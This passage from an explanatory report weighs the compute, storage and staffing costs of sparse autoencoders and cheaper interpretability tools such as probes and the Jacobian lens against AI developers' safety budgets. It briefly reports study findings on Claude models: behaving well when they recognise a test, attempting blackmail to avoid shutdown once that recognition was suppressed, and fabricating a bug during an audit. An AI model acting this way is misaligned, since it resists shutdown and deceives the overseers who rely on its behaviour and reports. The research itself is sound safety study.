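Deleting gendered words from the biographies later worked well too. Marks says this made him less confident that his method would work on harder problems, though he stands by the argument for it. One reply questioned whether such problems would come up in practice if developers put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability. AxBench shows that generated examples are very cheap, so the SAE has an advantage only where the right examples would be nearly impossible to make.

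Searching for unknown features with an SAE also depends on the SAE having learned them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial data from features they had chosen, and the SAEs they trained on it recovered only 9% of those features. SAEs may do better on real activations. If they don't, the problem is worse for discovery than for detection, because researchers can identify a bad probe from its test score but can't tell which features an SAE has missed by browsing its latents.

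SAEs have beaten other methods in some proper comparisons. Smith and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Karvonen and colleagues in which SAEs were better than other methods at stopping a model from using regular expressions (patterns for matching text) in code, but they consider most such successes niche or contrived. They also cite failures at removing dangerous knowledge and detecting deception, and argue that good uses shouldn't be this hard to find if SAEs were a big step forward.

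### What developers have done since

In an earlier progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team named scaling SAEs to larger models as one of its two main goals. After the 2025 results, Smith and colleagues announced that they were "deprioritising fundamental SAE research". They suspected that the field had invested too much in SAEs, though they didn't call them useless, and suggested looking for cheaper ways to train SAEs of acceptable quality.

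Nanda had moved away from hoping to reverse-engineer models completely by July 2025, when Rob Wiblin interviewed him. At the end of November, his team made the change official in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team would choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress on tasks with clear results. The post recommends "method minimalism", which means starting with prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and using more complex methods only when these have failed.

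A few weeks later, DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, which took an estimated three and a half times as much compute as the first suite. This is compatible with the team's decision to cut back on research into better SAEs, because the team still wanted SAEs for investigating puzzling behaviour, and a public suite lets other people use them for that. McDougall and Conmy, who are listed first on the Gemma Scope 2 paper, also co-wrote the negative-results post. Gemma Scope 2 largely reused the old training methods, and one addition, Matryoshka training, was an improvement the post had singled out as promising. The GPU time cost an estimated $375,000, which is small for Google, so the release is weak evidence of how the team would rank SAEs if compute were scarce.

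Developers particularly need these methods when they test a model for dangerous behaviour before release, because the model may recognise that it is being tested and behave well for that reason. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) pointed to Anthropic's work on this problem in Claude Sonnet, where simple activation steering was more effective than complex methods.

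Anthropic has since described another method that needs no dictionary. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. It estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later on. For each layer, they measure how a small change in the activation would alter the final layer's activations, and average the result over 1,000 prompts. This gives one square matrix $J_\ell$ per layer. To read an activation $h$, they compute

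$$\text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h))$$

where $W_U$ is the matrix the model already uses to turn its final activations into scores for each token. The output is a ranked list of words. Nobody has to choose a concept, label examples or write descriptions of latents, because the model's vocabulary supplies the labels.

The lens should be cheap to build. Computing its matrices takes one backward pass for each entry of the activation vector, and each pass covers every layer. Assuming 1,000 tokens per prompt, which is a guess, building the lens for all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B would take about 6.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 46 H100-hours, and cost about $180. A set of 42 residual-stream SAEs, one per layer with 131,072 latents each, would cost $5,700 in total. The lens matrices contain about half a billion numbers in total, and the SAEs about 39 billion.

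Gurnee and colleagues used the lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a test scenario where an AI system could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readings while the model was still processing the prompt. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 ordinary runs. When the researchers removed the directions for words like these, the share of runs in which the model's output stated that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. The ordinary runs had not revealed this tendency, which the developer would want to know about, and the researchers found it without training an SAE.

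They also applied the lens to transcripts from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one, the model failed to find a bug it had been asked to find and made one up. "Panic" appeared in the readings when it changed course, followed by "fake". The readings show what was going on inside the model, but someone reading the transcript could already see that it had made up the bug, so they are weaker evidence than the blackmail test that the lens finds things a check that uses less compute would miss.

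The lens also captures much less than an SAE is meant to. In its basic form it covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings in roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. The part of an activation it describes accounts for at most 10% of the variance. Gurnee and colleagues caution that a model might carry out well-practised misbehaviour without involving this part. They also checked their results with SAE latents and found signs that some latents were closer than the lens's directions to the representations they were looking for.

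Other researchers train a language model to describe activations in words. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that nobody can trace which part of the activation led to a given description, and that the description may include thoughts the other model never had. The essay as a whole criticises DeepMind's new approach. It argues that interpretability has overheads that methods without access to the model's internals don't, so comparing them on short-term results favours methods that meet the immediate target over those that improve understanding.

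That is a reason to keep funding some research that loses today's comparisons. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, from the team that ran the 113-dataset study, partly agrees. It says it is reasonable to keep working on more ambitious versions of SAEs, since a future form might be useful even if the current ones aren't, but it separates this from the belief that current SAEs work well. The distinction matters to a developer deciding whether to train a full suite for its next model, because it would be paying for current SAEs.

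## Whether the cost fits a realistic safety budget

For a developer that wants to use SAEs on each new model, "keeping pace" could mean any of three levels of coverage. The developer could train one useful SAE on a single layer, as Goodfire did for Kimi K2 Thinking. It could train a full suite, as Google DeepMind did for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. Or it could aim for a near-complete list of the concepts the model represents. For an open model with a trillion parameters, the single SAE costs less than a month of an engineer's time, while the near-complete list costs far more than training the model did.

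### Three calculations

The open example is Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. With its 32 billion active parameters, $6ND$ gives 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The frontier example is a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the largest that the research group Epoch AI had estimated for any model by September 2025. Later runs may well be larger. Developers rarely publish the shape of such models, so the calculations assume 100 layers, vectors of 10,000 numbers and a trillion active parameters. The parameter count is probably too high, but it affects only the harvest.

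The estimate for the single SAE assumes a million latents at one layer and 16 billion training tokens, as in the widest Gemma Scope SAEs. The estimate for the suite assumes three sites at every layer, five sparsity levels and 8 billion training tokens. It also assumes 37 latents for each entry of the activation vector, the same ratio as a 131,072-latent SAE on Gemma 2 9B.

The size of a near-complete list of concepts is a guess. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that there may be "a billion or more concepts in even a small model". He says Anthropic has found over 30 million in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that figure seems to include dead latents. The 12 million or so live latents are about 1% of a billion.

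OpenAI's largest SAE on GPT-4 had 16.8 million latents and trained on 40 billion tokens. If the tokens needed keep growing as the 0.65 power of width, a billion latents need

$$40 \times 10^{9} \times \left(\frac{10^{9}}{1.68 \times 10^{7}}\right)^{0.65} \approx 5.7 \times 10^{11} \text{ tokens}$$

or about 570 billion. With vectors of 10,000 numbers, $12dMT$ then gives about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for one layer. The table assumes a separate list of a billion latents for every layer, at one site and one sparsity level. Dollar figures use $3.99 per H100-hour and 40% of peak speed, and leave out storage.

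| | Kimi K2 | Share of its training compute | Run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Share of its training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One SAE | 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, $7,000 | 0.08% | 3.4 × 10²² FLOP, $94,000 | 0.007% |
| Full suite | 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP, $460,000 | 5.6% | 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, $1.5 million | 0.1% |
| Near-complete list | 3.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP, $8.3 billion | 1,000 times | 6.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, $19 billion | 14 times |
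| Near-complete list, ideal sparse kernels | 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, $1.4 billion | 170 times | 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, $3.2 billion | 2.3 times |

A single SAE is cheap for any developer that can afford the model. At the harvesting speed Goodfire measured, the estimated cost for Kimi doubles to about $14,000. If harvesting from the frontier model fell short of the theoretical speed by the same proportion, its SAE would cost about $325,000.

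The suite for the frontier model takes only a thousandth of the model's training compute because the training run used 170 times as much compute as Kimi K2's, while the suite is assumed to take only about three times as much as Kimi K2's suite. Holding the tokens at 8 billion may be unrealistic. Goodfire says that tens of millions of tokens can be enough for a useful SAE on a small model but that Kimi K2 Thinking needed billions, and OpenAI found that larger models need wider SAEs. With ten times the latents and ten times the tokens, the frontier model's suite would take 11% of the training compute and cost about $150 million. With the same change, Kimi K2's suite would take more than five times the compute used to train the model.

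Storage adds to both. At 16-bit precision, the activations for the original frontier suite would fill 48 petabytes, which would cost about $900,000 a month to store at Google's list price. The team could reduce this cost by working through a few layers at a time.

No plausible saving in arithmetic would bring the near-complete list for every layer within a realistic safety budget. With ideal sparse kernels, it would still take more than twice the compute of the frontier run, and with the roughly threefold speedup measured on a cross-layer transcoder, nearly five times. The estimate also starts from a low figure, because OpenAI stopped training its largest SAE before the error had levelled off. If training tokens had to grow in proportion to SAE width, the list would take 57 times the compute of the frontier run, or 9.5 times with ideal kernels.

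Whether the cost fits a safety budget depends on whether the layers can share one dictionary. Training a single dictionary of a billion latents would take 14% of the frontier run's compute, or 2.3% with ideal kernels. Nobody has shown that one dictionary can work for a whole model. This one would have 20 trillion parameters, and training it would fill the memory of about 4,000 H100s.

Even an SAE with a billion latents might miss a fifth to a quarter of the variation in GPT-4's activations. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to GPT-4 predicts an error of 0.25 at that width with 32 active latents, compared with 0.30 for their largest SAE. With 128 active latents, the predicted error is 0.20. These predictions are rough because they extrapolate to sixty times the width of the widest SAE the team trained.

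### What developers set aside for safety

OpenAI made the best-known promise of compute for safety in July 2023. It set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people, and promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Less than a year later, it disbanded the team. Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that, according to about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, the team never got close to 20%. OpenAI didn't respond to his requests for comment. In a 2024 letter, the company described the promise as a commitment to AI safety, without tying it to this team.

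The wording of the promise allowed very different amounts of compute. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it meant 20% every year, 5% every year, or 1% or 2% for three years with the bulk in the fourth. The promise also referred to the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, so if the company's total grew tenfold, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be only 2% of the new total. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team's actual share was about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

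Superalignment's interpretability group trained the 16-million-latent SAE on GPT-4. At today's H100 prices, the arithmetic for training it would cost between $37,000 and $220,000, depending on how much the sparse kernels saved and assuming GPT-4's vectors have 10,000 numbers. Yet the group lacked the compute to finish training it. Kahn doesn't say which requests OpenAI refused, so they may not have involved the SAE. By August 2024, three of the SAE paper's nine authors, Ilya Sutskever, Jan Leike and Jeffrey Wu, had left the company (Fortune, 2024).

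Anthropic measured how much of its AI research compute went to safety in a sample week in July 2026. The share was about 6%, as Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. For research carried out by AI, it was 12%. Anthropic considers both figures conservative because when compute advanced safety and capability equally, it counted that compute as capability work. It also cautions that compute is an imperfect measure because some safety research depends more on human expertise, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

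One week is a small sample, and a single large training run for either purpose could shift the share. Interpretability is also hard to place in these categories. Amodei wrote in 2025 that Anthropic would try to gain a commercial advantage from it, so some of the work might count as capability research under the company's rule.

Suppose a developer's research compute for a year is five times that of its largest training run, or 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If safety gets 6% of this and interpretability gets a tenth of the safety share, interpretability would have 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year, worth about $42 million. The multiple of five and the tenth are guesses.

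A suite for the frontier model would take less than 4% of the annual allowance, so the team could train one for a new model every quarter and still have 85% left. A suite with ten times the latents and tokens would take more than three and a half years of the allowance. With ideal sparse kernels, a near-complete list for every layer would take about 76 years of the allowance, or nearly eight years of the whole safety budget. The shared list is borderline, because it would take about ten months of the allowance with ideal kernels.

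The result depends heavily on how much research compute goes to safety. If safety got 1%, as Superalignment may have, four ordinary suites a year would use almost 90% of the interpretability allowance.

Interpretability also competes with safety work that is expected to produce results sooner. OpenAI says its new safety monitoring adds about 20% to compute (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If that overhead applied to a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, it would be 10²⁶ FLOP, enough for about 180 of the ordinary suites. So a developer that considers safety work urgent can find far more compute for it than a suite needs.

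### Proposals to enlarge the budget

Several people called for much larger shares in November 2026. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026), who posts under a pseudonym on the forum LessWrong, asks developers to commit a quarter of their compute to safety once models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The best public model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 169. ptd bases the 25% figure on nuclear plants, where safety often accounts for 20% to 30% of capital costs, and not on an estimate of how much compute AI safety research could put to good use.

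Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to log the purpose and GPU-hours of every computing job and publish the totals. In their example, a limit reduces capability research from 66% of a company's compute to 20%. Customers then get 51%, which leaves 29% for everything else. They believe thorough auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat. If they mean percentage points, the error could be as large as the entire share of research compute that Anthropic reported using for safety, and an outsider might struggle to tell whether a company had doubled its safety work.

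Extra compute for safety research could come from capability research or from customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that divides its compute among all three. Taking compute from capability research delays the next model, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait for the improvement. Taking it from customers does not change the schedule. Gan finds that taking compute from customers does less harm when finishing the next stage of development would greatly improve their service, and that taking it from capability research does less harm otherwise.

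In his baseline case, shifting compute from customers to safety early on reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%, depending on the starting risk. He assumes both the starting risks and that more safety compute produces knowledge that makes later models less dangerous. The second assumption is disputed for SAEs, since methods that need less compute outperformed them on most measurable tasks.

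### Chips, people and time

A team that can afford a suite may still not get the chips to train it. The frontier suite takes about 380,000 H100-hours, which is about 16 days on 1,000 chips or a day and a half on 10,000. At a leading developer, those chips are already in use for other work. OpenAI reassessed its compute budgets every quarter, and teams could request more GPUs in between. Kahn's sources said that leaders routinely turned down the Superalignment team's requests, and that when Sutskever stopped taking part, the team lost its only member with enough influence to argue for its share.

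Security may become another obstacle. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has set up highly restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. A harvest copies tens of petabytes of a model's activations to disk. If Anthropic protects those activations as carefully as the model's weights, the disks and the SAE training would also have to be inside the restricted clusters, where space is presumably scarcer.

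OpenAI's Superalignment team had about 25 people when the company disbanded it in May 2024. At an assumed $150 an hour, a team of that size would cost about $7.5 million a year, five times the cost of the arithmetic for one frontier suite. OpenAI probably paid more than that rate.

More compute does little to relieve a shortage of people who can interpret the results. Amodei expects a model to contain millions of circuits, the chains of features that carry out its reasoning. If each took about three hours to work out, as one attribution graph does, a million would take 1,500 working years. He says Anthropic is working on ways to automate the search.

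Tracing only the cases flagged for human review looks more manageable. Business Today reports that Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents sends about 50 high-priority cases a week to human reviewers. At three hours each, tracing them would occupy about four full-time researchers. But the three-hour figure comes from prompts of a few dozen words, and an agent's transcript can be thousands of times longer, so a team would have to pick out the few steps worth tracing.

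Time before release is also scarce. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would start pre-training its next model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur reports that Amodei called the delay substantial because leading US companies are often only a few months apart. In six weeks, a developer with 1,000 spare chips could train an ordinary suite and still have more than three weeks to examine the model. Ten researchers could trace about 800 short prompts in the same six weeks.

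A near-complete list for every layer doesn't fit into any such schedule. With ideal sparse kernels, producing it would occupy 100,000 H100s for about 11 months. By then, competitors would probably have released better models, and the developer might have replaced its own.

In the same announcement, Anthropic moved more than 100 employees to safety projects covering alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, on top of the dozens of technical staff it had already moved. Some of these people may work on interpretability, but the announcement is mainly evidence that a developer can enlarge its safety staff quickly when it decides to. Anthropic also made time for safety work by raising the standard it must meet before training begins and accepting the delay.

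### What outside researchers can reach

Outsiders can't train an SAE on models such as Claude or GPT-6 Astra at any price, because the developers don't release the weights. Ordinary customers see only the model's text output. In Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, the only team that failed to find the hidden objective had that kind of access.

Open models remove this obstacle, but the work is still expensive. A university group could plausibly raise $14,000 for one SAE on Kimi K2. The full suite would cost about $460,000 for compute and another $300,000 for each month the group stored all the activations, assuming they compressed as well as Goodfire's. The group would also need someone who could run a model across eight GPUs and record its activations without slowing it drastically. At 100 tokens per second, which Goodfire gives as an example speed for a naive implementation, collecting activations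 for 3 billion tokens would take almost a year.

Publicly funded projects meet part of the need. The National Deep Inference Fabric, led from Northeastern University with $9 million from the US National Science Foundation, runs large open models on shared hardware so that researchers elsewhere can read and change the models' activations. In July 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute announced the Alignment Project, with more than £15 million for outside research and access to cloud computing. The American grant would pay for about 20 suites on Kimi K2 if it all went to GPU time, but most such projects spend heavily on staff and software.

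Amodei argues that academics can do a lot of interpretability research without huge computing resources. The 2025 work comparing SAEs with methods that need less compute supports this, since it used SAEs that Google DeepMind had already trained and released for free. But these SAEs cover models far smaller than the leading ones. Outsiders can use them to test whether a method works in principle, but not to check how much a developer understands about the model it is about to release.

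Embedded evaluators could narrow this gap. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and he committed Anthropic to doing so. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises these evaluators access to systems and data comparable to what its internal risk assessment teams have. The first evaluators have begun work, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

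Evaluators who had to train their own SAEs would need thousands of GPU-hours as well as access to the system, and that access doesn't necessarily come with the compute. Letting them use the developer's existing tools would be much cheaper, but they would then rely on the developer's choice of layers and training text. A linear probe or the Jacobian lens is cheap enough for evaluators to build themselves if they can read the activations.

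### The 2027 goal and the case for hurrying

Amodei's 2025 essay makes the best-known argument for spending more. He worries that training could produce models that deceive people or seek power, and he doesn't trust behavioural tests to reveal this, since a deceptive model would behave well during the test. He hopes for an eventual "brain scan" that would probably catch a wide range of problems, including deception and vulnerability to jailbreaks. He compares it to a doctor's use of MRI, with developers scanning the model, treating the problem by further training, and then scanning again.

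In the essay, Amodei says Anthropic's goal is that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, but he would only bet strongly on reaching that point within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. He also thinks AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. On these dates, such AI would arrive three to nine years before a dependable way to inspect it. He adds that partial progress still helps, because each advance makes some problems easier to find.

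Anthropic has since used the Jacobian lens to find the tendency towards blackmail that ordinary tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had missed, which is the kind of detection Amodei wanted. But a few successes can't show what proportion of problems interpretability detects, so they can't establish that it detects "most model problems". A fair test would involve planting many different problems in a set of models, giving investigators a fixed time to look for them, and counting the problems found and the false alarms. Anthropic's auditing game was a test of this kind, but with a single planted problem.

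Amodei's proposals have changed as models have advanced. In 2025, he mostly wanted interpretability to move faster. He urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into it, and hoped that export controls on chips would give the United States a lead of a year or two, part of which it could use to get interpretability ready. In September 2026, he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, and called for companies to slow down. He thinks an extra year or two for alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Under his 2025 forecast, two extra years would give interpretability enough time only if powerful AI arrived late or interpretability matured early.

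Goodfire describes infrastructure as one of two pillars of interpretability, alongside research, and its activation harvest from Kimi K2 Thinking shows that good engineering can make a single SAE feasible. The same approach might work for a suite, since the main problems there are writing activations to disk fast enough and keeping many training jobs supplied with them. The near-complete list would need a new method, such as one that learned a shared dictionary for all the layers, because almost all of its cost is in the training arithmetic.

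Anthropic's researchers judged a complete list too expensive with the methods of 2024, and Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has stopped trying to explain whole models. In the team's pragmatic view, a developer that wants to know whether a model recognises when it is being tested does not need a billion latents, most of which would concern things like place names and punctuation. Some critics who once shared Amodei's view also doubt that interpretability can provide highly reliable protection against deception at any budget.

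Amodei's argument is hardest to answer when a developer wants to rule something out. One well-understood latent can be enough to show that a model is planning to deceive its users, but showing that it isn't requires knowing that the dictionary has no gaps where the deception would appear, and an ordinary suite can't establish that. Even a billion latents would probably leave gaps, so a developer that paid for them all would still need other evidence, such as behavioural tests and monitoring, before it could call the model safe.
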